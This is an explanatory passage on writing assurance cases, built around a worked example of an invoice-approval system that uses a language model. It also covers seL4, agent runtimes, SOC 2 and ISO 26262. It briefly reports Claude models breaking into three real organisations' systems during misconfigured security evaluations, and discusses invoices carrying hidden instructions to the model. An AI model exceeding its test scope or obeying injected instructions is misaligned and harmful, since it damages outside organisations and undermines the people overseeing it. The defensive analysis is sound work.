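The wholesaler wants to make two claims. Claim 1 is that no payment leaves its account unless an authorised reviewer has approved that amount for that recipient. Claim 2 is that it pays no fraudulent invoice. For each part of the system, the analyst asks whether either claim could fail if the part misbehaved:

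| Part | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, approval service and key store | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions on the bank account | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers' logins, and the amount and recipient on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers' judgement | No | Yes |
| The model's summary | No | Yes, if reviewers rely on it |
| Purchase orders and delivery records | No | Yes |
| The register of suppliers' bank details | No | Yes |

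The screen copies the amount and the account number from the payment request itself, so the model can't hide them from the reviewer. Claim 1 would hold even if reviewers approved every request without reading it. Claim 2 depends on everything claim 1 depends on, as well as people's attention and records that the guard never uses.

The two claims also differ in how likely they are to be true. Suppose 0.5% of invoices are fraudulent and reviewers miss 10% of those:

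20,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 10

The wholesaler would pay about 10 fraudulent invoices a year, each with a valid approval. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the probability that they catch all 100 fraudulent invoices is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Claim 2 is therefore almost certainly false as written. The wholesaler could instead claim that it expects to pay about 10 fraudulent invoices a year at its present volume.

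Even that figure depends on where the 0.5% came from. If the wholesaler counted only the frauds its reviewers caught, the 100 it knows about are 90% of the total. The true number is then about 111, and about 11 get through.

### One key store behind two safeguards

The wholesaler appears to have two safeguards against an unapproved payment. The guard refuses any payment without a signed approval. If a payment gets past it, the morning comparison should find an entry on the bank statement with no matching record in the log.

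However, the keys for signing approvals and log records are in the same key store, run by the same administrator. Someone who takes over that administrator's account can sign a false approval, which the guard accepts. They can then sign a matching log record, so the morning comparison shows no mismatch.

Suppose each safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that somebody takes over the key store that year, the chance of both failing is at least 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the first estimate.

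Putting the two keys in separate stores with different administrators would help. So would sending each reviewer a weekly list, taken from the bank statement, of the payments recorded under their name. A reviewer might notice a payment they never approved, but could easily miss it in a list of about 100. Linking the log records with hashes would not help, because the attacker adds a false record at the time of the payment rather than altering an old one.

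The analyst can find dependencies like this one by sorting the entries by component and then by administrator, and looking for anything that appears under two safeguards the case treats as separate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, lists software, communication, calibration and power among the things that backup components may share. An analyst at the wholesaler could add login services, cloud accounts and people.

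Assumptions in different cases can also conflict. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist that covers whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. For example, the accounts department might assume that the bank holds every payment to a new recipient for a day, while the treasury department has switched off the delay to pay urgent bills.

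### Four completed entries

The wholesaler's entry for its bank permissions supports both claims:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the guard can send money from the company's account |
| Component and version | Permissions on the main bank account, as exported on 1 September 2026, and guard version 3.1 |
| Claims that need it | 1 and 2 |
| What fails if it is false | Somebody can make a payment that no reviewer has seen |
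| Grounds | Two people checked the export, and the bank refused a trial payment from an ordinary staff login |
| Who answers for it | The treasurer |
| Contrary observation | A payment on the bank statement that is missing from the guard's log, or a new user with payment rights |
| How somebody watches | The morning comparison, and a bank alert to the treasurer whenever permissions change |
| When it lapses | At any change in permissions or in the bank's services, and in any case on 31 December 2026 |
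| What happens then | Payments stop until the treasurer has checked the permissions again |

The key store also supports both claims, but the evidence for it is weaker:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the approval service can get an approval signed, and only the log service can get a log record signed |
| Component and version | Key store, firmware 7.2, with the access list of 12 August 2026 |
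| Claims that need it | 1 and 2, and the morning comparison |
| What fails if it is false | An attacker can forge an approval and the log record that would otherwise expose it |
| Grounds | The maker's certificate for this firmware, and a review of the access list. Nothing supports the administrator's honesty except a background check |
| Who answers for it | The head of IT security, who does not administer the key store |
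| Contrary observation | More signatures than the two services asked for, or a payment that a reviewer doesn't recognise |
| How somebody watches | A daily comparison of signature counts, and the reviewers' weekly lists |
| When it lapses | When the firmware, the access list or the administrator changes, and in any case on 30 June 2027 |
| What happens then | Two directors confirm every payment by phone until the review is complete |

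The daily comparison uses a count that the key store itself supplies. It could expose somebody using a stolen password, but not a key store whose software an attacker has altered to report false counts. The weekly lists come from the bank, so they don't have this weakness.

The reviewers' entry supports only claim 2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewers reject at least 90% of fraudulent invoices |
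| Component and version | Four trained reviewers, approval screen version 5, the current model, and at most 30 invoices each per day |
| Claims that need it | 2 |
| What fails if it is false | The company pays more than about 10 fraudulent invoices a year |
| Grounds | Reviewers rejected 180 of 200 planted invoices over the past two years |
| Who answers for it | The finance director |
| Contrary observation | Reviewers miss 10 or more of the next 50 planted invoices |
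| How somebody watches | Internal audit plants two invoices a week |
| When it lapses | When the screen, model, workload or team changes, and otherwise after six months |
| What happens then | A second person reviews every invoice above $5,000 until there is a new test result |

The grounds don't fully support the assumption. With 20 misses in 200, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 14% at 95% confidence, so the wholesaler might pay 14 fraudulent invoices a year, even if real frauds are no harder to spot than the planted ones. The threshold of 10 misses in 50 allows for bad luck, since reviewers with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would reach it about once in 40 tests.

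The model's entry also supports only claim 2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The summary agrees with the invoice on who is asking for payment, for what, and into which account |
| Component and version | The model release of 3 June 2026, prompt version 14 and invoice reader 2.2 |
| Claims that need it | 2 |
| What fails if it is false | Reviewers judge an invoice by facts that aren't in it |
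| Grounds | No disagreement in 600 of last year's invoices |
| Who answers for it | The manager of the accounts system |
| Contrary observation | Any disagreement on those points |
| How somebody watches | A clerk compares 20 summaries a week with the original invoices |
| When it lapses | When the model, prompt or invoice reader changes, and otherwise after three months |
| What happens then | The screen shows the original invoice without a summary |

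The formula for clean test runs puts the error rate below 0.5% after 600 agreements, which would still allow 100 wrong summaries a year. As far as the wholesaler knows, nobody wrote those 600 invoices to mislead a language model, so the test is poor evidence of how the model would handle an invoice in which a fraudster had hidden instructions to it.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

The wholesaler can record only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes how to look for the others. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the Claims, Arguments, Evidence approach. They consider a case finished when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

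A vague doubt can become a defeater when someone investigates it. Suppose an auditor feels uneasy about the reviewers' 90%, then finds that every planted invoice came from a made-up supplier, whereas several of last year's real frauds imitated existing suppliers and changed only the bank details. She now has a defeater that challenges the evidence. Other defeaters challenge a claim directly, or challenge the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

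The wholesaler might show that the auditor is mistaken. If she is right, it could repeat the test with imitations of real suppliers. It might also realise that it had been relying on a clerk who phones suppliers whenever their bank details change. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a missing assumption an "unknown known", the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase for things people assume without knowing it. The wholesaler would then add an entry for the phone calls and look for evidence that the clerk makes them.

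Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording doubts that proved groundless, because later reviewers may well have the same ones. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can misuse such records by listing many trivial defeaters and leaving out a serious one.

The people who build a case are badly placed to find its faults, because they want it to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that the team review the case first, followed by coworkers who didn't work on it and then outsiders, with the team revising it after each round. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

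Some doubts remain after all this. Bloomfield and Rushby call them residual doubts, and judge each by its risk, meaning how likely the problem is multiplied by how much harm it would do. They sort them into three levels:

- A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so the developers can't accept it as residual. They have to eliminate it or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but several together could exceed it.
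- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

Suppose the wholesaler's threshold is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Ten fraudulent payments averaging $4,000 would cost $40,000, which counts as minor. The wholesaler also expects to lose $8,000 to duplicate invoices and $5,000 to wrong exchange rates. Each loss is acceptable by itself, but together they come to $53,000, so the wholesaler must reduce at least one.

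Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a limit on the probability that a claim is false:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(the argument has a gap) + P(the evidence misleads) + P(a step lacks good justification)

The limit holds even if the doubts are related, because adding the probabilities never understates the total. It assumes that every residual doubt has been identified. Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for probability estimates good enough to show whether a doubt matters. They don't count a suspicion that a step in the argument is wrong as a residual doubt, and the developers have to investigate it.

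Small doubts about the components of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that a fragment with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach about 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence in components that involve predictions about the future.

### Changes that reopen an entry

An entry with a lapse date gets a review eventually, but some changes require one immediately. The wholesaler could agree on a table like this in advance:

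| Change | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The entries for the summary and the reviewers |
| The agent gets a tool for updating suppliers' bank details | The same two entries, plus a new one for the tool |
| The agent gets permission to approve invoices under $100 | The entries for the key store and the reviewers, and claim 1 itself |
| The bank launches a phone app that can make payments | The entry for the bank permissions |

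A new model affects the reviewers' entry because the planted invoices went through the old model first, so the 90% measures the reviewers and that model together. The bank permissions and the key store don't need another review as long as the new model has no more access than the old one.

The new tool could defeat the reviewers' check. Reviewers compare the account number on an invoice with the supplier register, and if a malicious invoice could cause the model to change the register, the two numbers would match. The permission to approve small invoices makes the model one of the approvers, which changes what claim 1 means. The wholesaler then has to put the model in the trusted base for claim 1 or restrict that claim to invoices of $100 or more.

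The phone app is the easiest change to miss, because nobody at the wholesaler changed anything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change. Someone has to decide which changes are material, preferably before a new product's launch depends on the answer.

Software can enforce some of these rules. *StatClaim* (2026) describes a system that turns statistical claims into Lean proofs and issues certificates for them. Before issuing a certificate, the system compares the Lean version and the libraries with the versions it expects, and records hashes of the relevant files. If a library has changed unexpectedly, the proof contains an unexpected assumption, the proof fails or the check runs out of time, the claim stays unresolved and the system issues no certificate. Similarly, in L3M a person approves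 a hash of the exact build instruction files, and any later edit withdraws the approval until somebody reads them again.

The wholesaler could do this for the model, the prompt and the guard. A hash can't detect a tired reviewer or a change in fraudsters' methods, so those entries need dates and repeated tests.

Test environments need entries as well. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Such an evaluation assumes that everything the model can reach is part of the test. The contrary observation would be a connection to any address outside the test, and a separate network device could watch for one and stop the run. The entry should lapse whenever somebody edits the network settings or a more capable model arrives. If the new model can break into systems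 that the old one couldn't, a gap in the test network that may have done little harm before now puts other organisations at risk, so the developers have to reconsider what fails if the assumption is false, even though the network hasn't changed.

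## Stating what is not claimed

The wholesaler's entries record what its two claims depend on, but readers can still draw conclusions that neither claim supports. Someone who hears that the invoice system has an assurance case may think it keeps suppliers' prices secret. Neither claim is about secrecy, and the company that runs the language model receives every invoice. The case therefore needs a non-claim, an explicit statement of a property or threat that the case doesn't cover.

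### Assumptions, residual risks and non-claims

Authors often mix non-claims with assumptions and residual risks under the heading "limitations". The wholesaler has examples of all three:

| Kind | Example | If the bad event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the guard can send money from the account | Somebody makes a payment that no reviewer approved, and claim 1 is false |
| Residual risk | Reviewers will approve about 10 fraudulent invoices a year | The company loses about $40,000, which the revised claim 2 already allows for |
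| Non-claim | The case does not cover the secrecy of invoices | A competitor learns what the company pays for salmon, and both claims are still true |

Writers can sort an item by asking whether the bad event would make the claim false. If it would, the claim rests on an assumption that the event won't happen. If it wouldn't, the item is a residual risk when the claim already allows for the event, and a non-claim when the claim is about something else. Somebody has to watch each assumption, and somebody with authority has to accept each residual risk, which requires knowing roughly how large it is. Readers need to know about a non-claim before they rely on the system for the missing property.

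The most harmful mistake is to present an assumption as a non-claim. The sentence "This case does not cover attacks on the key store" does this, because someone who takes over the key store can make a payment that no reviewer approved, which would make claim 1 false. The wholesaler has to list the key store's security as an assumption or add "unless an attacker controls the key store" to the claim.

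*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for AI agents, lists "the non-bypass assumption" among its residual risks. The guarantees that depend on the system's checks fail if an agent can bypass them, so this is an assumption, as its name suggests. The same list includes the accuracy of a "semantic firewall", a language model that helps decide which content reaches the agent. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well this component resists attack. Without that evidence, nobody can make an informed decision to accept the risk.

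Whether something should be listed as an assumption or a residual risk can also depend on the claim. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), an AI agent proposes changes to a company's infrastructure, and other software checks signed evidence before letting them through. The paper treats false evidence signed by a compromised source as a residual risk. This is reasonable if the claim is that every change had properly signed evidence. If the claim is that every change was safe, the case has to assume that the sources are not compromised.

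For the same reason, one organisation's non-claim often becomes another's assumption. None of Philipp's guarantees for his security software cover timing leaks that his tools did not exercise. His proof that the AES code computes the right function would still be correct if the code's running time revealed the key, but anyone who uses the code to keep a secret is assuming that it has no such leak. Customers who rely on attestation make a similar assumption about physical attacks, which chip makers exclude from their claims. Suppliers' non-claims are therefore a good place to look for missing assumptions.

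### What L3M's developers do not claim

Eisenach and colleagues include a paragraph headed "What is not claimed" in their paper on the agent runtime L3M. They have no safety theorem for a whole session, and their theorems don't cover the quality of the model's choices. Each theorem is about a single check. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together but have not proved it.

Eisenach and colleagues write that a hijacked model can do what its grant allows, "and nothing more", which is a claim about the whole runtime. The point about the model's choices is a true non-claim, because a model that writes a bad patch has not exceeded its permissions. The point about combining the checks is an assumption, because the claim would be false if two correct checks left a gap between them.

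There is also no proof that a malicious Lean program can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. Loading Lean source can itself run code, so L3M first inspects the program's syntax and rejects anything outside a restricted form. Tests support this protection, but no theorem covers the whole loading process. The claim that agents can safely write their own tools therefore also assumes that the protection works.

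Much of the paragraph is admirably specific. For example, an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file it has permission to upload, and L3M can't get the key back. L3M also has a filter that removes text resembling passwords from tool output. A reader might take the filter for a guarantee, so Eisenach and colleagues state that they claim nothing for it. But they dismiss "side channels" and "denial of service" in a few words. Readers who don't already know that a program's timing can reveal a key will learn little from that.

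The appendix contains a non-claim that is more exact than most can be, because the developers proved it in Lean. An agent's permissions don't always stay within the stored permissions of the agent at the top of its tree. Even the top agent's own children can exceed them, because a child also receives access to its parent's Git branches, which the parent's stored permissions don't list. The developers proved this with a counterexample, then proved a weaker limit that allows for the extra access.

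L3M's guarantee that a group of agents can't overspend shows why the limit should be next to the claim. The theorem covers only one round of lending, in which

total lent to the children + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's budget

Later loans and repayments would need another proof. The developers mention this limit in a separate column of their table of guarantees, so someone who copies only the guarantee into a presentation will overstate what was proved. Adding "in one round of lending" to the guarantee itself would be safer.

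### The non-goals of "When AI Agents Commit"

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses agents that act on out-of-date information. An agent might read the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then think for several seconds before placing an order. During those seconds, the certifier may revoke the certificate. The paper's system records what the agent read. In its strict mode, it accepts the order only if nothing the agent read has changed, and it prevents further changes until the database has permanently stored the order. A weaker mode accepts the order if it still satisfies the rules under the current values.

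He and Yu warn that their system "does not establish semantic truth". The warning is necessary because readers might assume that an order which passes so many checks must be justified, but it is too abstract to help most of them. In this example, it means that the certificate could be current and unchanged but false, and the order could still go through.

Under the heading "Explicit Non-Goals", He and Yu write that the system does not discover for itself what an order depends on. This assumes that whoever installs the system makes sure it records every relevant dependency. They are unclear about what happens if one is missing. They warn that the system may not refuse the order, but in the next paragraph they write that "uncaptured external dependencies fail closed", meaning that it does refuse. They may have meant dependencies that the system has recorded but can't protect from change, since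 it rejected an order with one of these in their tests. The system can't reject an order because of a dependency it has no record of, so users should rely on the warning.

The introduction reports that the prototype demonstrated "100% safety conformance", but the paper doesn't state these limits until near the end. The figure means that the prototype behaved correctly in 28 scenarios. He and Yu devised the scenarios themselves, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail in use. They acknowledge that these tests prove nothing beyond their formal assumptions, and saying so briefly in the introduction would have prevented a misunderstanding.

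It also helps to explain why an exclusion exists. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions, and lists as non-goals the correctness of its policies, the accuracy of its interpretation and the safety of the agent's reasoning. To guarantee that an action matches what somebody intended, the system would need a component that interprets meaning, which would become part of the trusted computing base. Readers can then see that the exclusion follows from the design and is unlikely to disappear in the next version.

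### seL4's published limits

The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel publish a separate page about the limits of their proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these entries, among others:

| Outside the proof | What this means in practice |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | People have reviewed about 340 lines on ARM processors by hand |
| Boot code | The proof starts once the kernel is in memory and in a correct initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines |
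| Hardware | A fault, tampering or a cosmic ray that changes memory could make the proof's predictions wrong |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so somebody must verify its driver |
| Timing channels | The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing |

Part of the argument about virtual memory holds only if the developers identified every necessary condition. The proof checker can't confirm that they did. The developers acknowledge that they could have missed one, and write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

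The entry on timing began as an assumption that the formal hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers write that they know this is false, so they limit the confidentiality claim to the channels in the model. Other authors who learn that an assumption is false should limit their claims in the same way, because a claim can't depend on something they know is untrue.

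seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs for each version of the kernel. For the Sabre Lite board, the developers have proved correct behaviour, integrity and confidentiality, and have extended the proof to the compiled program. For the IMX8MM-EVK, another board with the same processor architecture, they list only correct behaviour. "seL4 is proved to keep secrets" is therefore true of one board, within the limits above, but goes beyond what they have proved for the other.

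The limits also change over time. seL4's developers recount that in 2009 they had proved only that the C code matched its specification, so users had to trust the compiler and linker. They have since removed both from their list of assumptions for configurations with a proof about the compiled program, provided the build uses the right settings.

seL4's defect record suggests that the project excluded the right things from its claims. Its developers report no failures of functional correctness in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but it agrees with the study by Fonseca and colleagues, who found bugs around the proved protocols but none in them.

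### Four tests of a good non-claim

A good non-claim names something that readers would otherwise infer from the claim. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, rejects four such inferences about seL4:

- Anyone who downloads seL4 has a verified kernel.
- A system built on a verified kernel is itself verified.
- Verified software has no bugs.
- "Verified" means the same thing when other projects use it.

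A useful way to write non-claims is to write down the claim, list what a hopeful customer might conclude from it, and state which conclusions don't follow. Yingqi Zhang similarly states that Agent libOS can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data, which someone might otherwise expect of a system that controls who receives data.

A good non-claim also describes what could happen. The seL4 entry about devices states that a device might overwrite the kernel and that somebody needs to verify its driver. "Direct memory access is out of scope" would have excluded the same thing but helped only specialists.

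Each time an assurance case makes a claim, it should also say what it is not claiming. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists programming errors that the proofs rule out, and introduces the list with the words "Provided the proof assumptions are true". Five of the six entries also repeat that the result applies to verified configurations.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is less consistent in stating what it does not claim. It tests simple rules for deciding whether an AI agent's records can answer questions such as who authorised an action. A rule that accepted any record containing a trace was wrong in 48 of 64 cases, or 75%. In the results section, Solozobov warns that the figures do not estimate how common inadequate records are among companies. He deliberately made 56 of the 64 synthetic cases inadequate, so a rule that accepted every record would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. The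 abstract gives the 75% figure without this warning.

Finally, a non-claim should change when the system does. If the wholesaler moves the language model to its own servers, the outside provider will no longer receive invoices. If the agent becomes able to email suppliers, it might send one supplier's prices to another. Either change would require rewriting the statement about secrecy, so that statement should have a version number and a responsible person, as the entries for assumptions do.

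Suppose the wholesaler's first attempt at a disclaimer is:

> No system is completely secure, and users remain responsible for appropriate use.

This could apply to any product, and it would still be true after almost any change to the system. A version that passes the tests might be:

> A reviewer has approved the amount and recipient of every payment. This does not mean that invoices stay secret. The company that runs the language model receives all of them, including prices and bank details. If someone broke into its systems, a competitor could learn what we pay, and a fraudster could use the details to imitate a supplier. This statement covers the model release of 3 June 2026. The manager of the accounts system will revise it if we change where the model runs or where the agent can send data.

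A slide may have room only for "Every payment has a reviewer's approval, but the model's provider sees every invoice," which still includes the claim and its most important limit. The longer version also shows a connection with claim 2. A leak would not by itself make claim 2 false, but it could lead to more convincing frauds, so the wholesaler should then reconsider its estimate of 10 fraudulent payments a year.

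### Objections to publishing non-claims

With enough exclusions, a claim can cover almost nothing. Suppose the wholesaler excluded new suppliers from claim 2, and they sent 5% of all invoices but 60% of the fraudulent ones. The claim would then cover only 40% of fraudulent invoices. A case should therefore estimate, where possible, how much of the harm each exclusion leaves outside the claim. Developers can also measure how useful the system is within its limits. For example, L3M's benchmark results suggest that it can still do useful work with only its tame tools.

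Customers may complain that non-claims shift risk onto them, and it's true that seL4's developers leave the drivers to whoever builds the final system. But a device could overwrite the kernel whether or not the developers mentioned it, and their warning lets the builder verify the driver or choose a different device. This defence works only for people who can act on the warning. A company that builds a drone on seL4 can verify a driver, but somebody who buys the drone can't, so the company should deal with the problem rather than just repeat the warning in the manual. These are arguments about fairness, and seL4's defect record provides no evidence about who bears the harm when something goes wrong.

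A list of exclusions could help attackers. The seL4 record doesn't settle whether it does, because it covers defects, not attacks. Chip makers openly exclude physical attacks, but people who attack hardware would think of opening the machine anyway. It seems sensible to publish the type of harm and keep operational details for auditors. The wholesaler, for example, can admit that its reviewers miss some frauds without publishing the forgeries that fooled them.

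Probably the most serious objection to non-claims is that nobody reads them. Andronick evidently thought seL4's users needed a talk about what "verified" means, although that is an expert's warning and not a study of readers. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command in a prompt they had to answer, so customers probably won't find an exclusion on page 40. Requiring every case to have a limitations section wouldn't help much either, because reviewers might check only that the section exists, just as Solozobov's rule accepted any record with a trace in it.

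Software can enforce some exclusions, so they don't depend on anyone reading them. The configuration files for verified versions of seL4 have names ending in `_verified.cmake`, and a company could make its build fail if it used any other configuration file. But a script can't stop a customer from believing that invoices stay secret. The best available remedy for exclusions like that is to put the limit in the same sentence as the claim, so that anyone quoting the claim would have to remove the limit deliberately.

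## How buyers and auditors use and check the list

Suppose the food wholesaler sells its invoice system to a hospital group, and the hospital's finance director wants to know what she has to do before relying on it. One entry in the case states that only the guard can send money from the company's account. The wholesaler's treasurer had evidence for that, but the hospital uses a different bank, so somebody there has to take over the entry and collect new evidence. The same is true of the reviewers' 90% catch rate, because the hospital has different reviewers.

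The list also shows the buyer which failures would remain even if every certificate were in order. The key store's certificate covers its firmware but not an administrator who takes a bribe. The buyer could split the administrator's job between two people or buy insurance, but only if she knows about the gap.

She should also compare the list with those of the hospital's other products. If the invoice system, the payroll service and the appointment system all depend on one company to log staff in, a break-in at that company could compromise all three. After researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging library, in December 2021, many organisations struggled to find out which of their products contained it. A buyer with a searchable table of its suppliers' dependencies could have started by searching it for Log4j.

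Security certification, auditing and car manufacturing each have an established way of passing assumptions from seller to buyer.

### Assumptions in a Common Criteria security target

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a security target, which describes the product and what an independent laboratory will evaluate. The process works like this:

1. The vendor lists the threats, the security policies that apply, and its assumptions about the product's surroundings.
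2. It sets objectives for the product and separate objectives for the environment.
3. It traces every threat, policy and assumption to at least one objective. An assumption may lead only to objectives for the environment, so the vendor can't assume that its own product behaves well.
4. The laboratory checks this reasoning and tests the product. It also checks that the manuals explain how customers can meet the environment objectives.
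5. The customer meets them.

A widely used template for routers and similar devices contains the assumption A.REGULAR_UPDATES, that an administrator regularly installs the vendor's security fixes. The matching environment objective, OE.UPDATES, turns the assumption into a duty. The laboratory treats the assumption as true and doesn't test it, since it can't know who will buy the router. If the customer never installs the fixes, the certificate doesn't change, but an attacker may be able to get in through a flaw the vendor has already repaired.

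A vendor can also assume so much that the certificate is of little use. In 2002, Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at level 4 of the scheme's seven assurance levels. The evaluation used a US government profile that was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and assumed that any connected computers were under the same management. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, noted that this ruled out connecting the machine to the internet. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Buyers could have learned from the assumptions, but not from the level alone, that the certificate offered no assurance against hostile machines on the network.

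### Customer controls in a SOC 2 report

Companies that sell online services often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

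The company's managers first describe the service and the controls they operate. The description includes any complementary user entity controls, which are steps the managers assumed customers ("user entities") would take when the managers designed the company's controls. The accountants then consider whether the two sets of controls together would meet the company's commitments. They test only the company's controls, and they state in their opinion that they did not evaluate the customers' controls.

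Each customer therefore has to go through the list, assign someone to every control and check that the person carries it out. If customers must close the accounts of employees who leave, the hospital can compare last quarter's leavers with its active accounts. The service company may still receive a clean report when nobody checks, because the opinion covers only the service company's own controls.

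A service's security can depend heavily on what its customers do. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company. About 165 organisations were potentially exposed. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The affected accounts did not use multi-factor authentication, which Snowflake had left customers to switch on. Switching it on was simple, but a list of customer duties couldn't have made anybody do it. A service company can reduce the risk that customers leave such a setting off by making it compulsory.

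SOC 2 reports also help buyers find shared suppliers. A service company may use the carve-out method, which leaves a supplier's controls out of the audit, but it must describe what it assumes the supplier does. If the hospital's payroll and invoice services both carve out the same cloud provider, neither report covers the provider's controls, and the hospital needs to ask for the provider's own report.

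### Assumptions of use under ISO 26262

A chip maker often designs a chip before it knows which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip maker invents a plausible context, derives safety requirements from it, and develops the chip to meet them. It then lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. For example, the manual might state that if the chip stops responding, a separate circuit must restart it within 50 milliseconds.

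The company that puts the chip into a braking system has to check each assumption against the real design. If its circuit takes 80 milliseconds, longer than assumed, the company must analyse whether the difference threatens a safety goal. If the brakes can tolerate the delay, the engineers record why. Otherwise, somebody has to change the braking system or the chip, or choose another chip.

The braking company needs its own safety case, which is incomplete until it deals with the chip maker's assumptions. The company therefore has to decide what to do about any assumption that isn't met, whereas a customer can file a Common Criteria certificate or a SOC 2 report without acting on it. The braking company's model seems the best of the three for AI, provided the buyer has engineers who can do the analysis.

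The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what can happen when nobody checks an assumption. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. Engineers had left one number, related to horizontal speed, without protection against overflow because it could not grow too large on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed, the guidance unit shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed the same way. The official inquiry found that the source code did not record why the engineers had left the number unprotected, and that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path.

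The developer of a general-purpose language model also does not know where customers will use it, but the model comes without an equivalent safety manual. After working through the RobotCorp example, Barrett and colleagues concluded that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, and that frontier developers do not make them available. Most buyers therefore have to guess what the developer assumed.

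### An audit in five steps

The hospital hires an auditor to examine the invoice system. She has the wholesaler's case, its list of assumptions and its sales brochure.

She begins by comparing the brochure with the case. For every promise, she looks for a claim that supports it and marks any promise that goes further. "A human approves every payment" matches claim 1 if the approval comes before the payment and can stop it. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes recording how enforceable each approval was:

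| Type of control | What it means for an action |
|---|---|
| Gate before execution | The system can hold the action until somebody decides |
| Delegated control | Other software, closer to the action, enforced the decision |
| Runtime control | The action finished without a firm review beforehand |
| Observation only | The evidence arrived after the action, or after the agent had given up |

The word "approved" in a brochure could mean any of these. Wang works for Ond Holdings and tested his own implementation on 96 recorded sequences of actions, which he expanded from 24 examples. That sample is too small to show that the system prevents harm, but an auditor can use the categories to ask a precise question.

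Next, she reruns the proofs and rebuilds the programs on a clean computer. She should download the prover and compiler from their developers, because a ready-made machine from the wholesaler could contain altered copies. She compares the axiom report with the assumptions in the case, and the hash of her build with the hash in the case. A hash mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as the compiler writing the date into the file, but she shouldn't apply the proof to the wholesaler's file until somebody has explained the difference.

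She then checks that the running versions match the case, which covers guard version 3.1 and the model release of 3 June 2026. She can compute the guard's hash herself on the hospital's server. The model is harder to check, because suppliers often offer a name such as "latest" that refers to different models from month to month. She should look in the settings for a dated release, then compare it with the supplier's records of past requests. She should also export the bank permissions again, since they may have changed even if the program has not.

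For the fourth step, she tests some of the assumptions. Suppose the full list has 60 entries, and three are false. If she picks 10 at random, her chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 43%

With 30 entries, it rises to 88%, so a small random sample is a weak check on the whole list. She should test every entry whose failure would cause serious harm, plus a random selection of the others that she doesn't disclose to the wholesaler in advance.

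When an entry states that records exist, the auditor should pick one payment and try to answer specific questions about it from the records alone. Solozobov uses eight kinds of question, covering who acted, with what authority, what they did, under which policy, on what basis, what the action touched, at what stage, and how well somebody had verified the record. In his benchmark, a rule that accepted any case with a ledger overstated the evidence in half of the 64 cases, because the ledger often lacked the answer. His stricter method never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56%, so it would not replace the auditor's judgement.

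It also helps if the system recorded its assumptions when it acted, a step that Wang's design includes. If a payment record shows that somebody confirmed a supplier's bank details by phone on 3 March, the auditor can look for the call. Without that entry, she can find out the current details but not what the system relied on in March.

Last, she looks for trusted parts that are missing from the list. She should start from the computers rather than the list, and ask which other machines connect to the guard, who can install software on it, and which accounts can make payments. She can also check the hospital's financial accounts to see which outside companies it pays. For each part she finds, she can ask what would happen to claim 1 if that part misbehaved. If the answer is unclear, she can make the part misbehave in a test copy.

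For each assumption she tried to test, the auditor should report whether it held, failed or could not be tested, and if it could not be tested, why. If she counts the assumptions she could not test as passes, a wholesaler that refuses access will get a better report than one that grants it.

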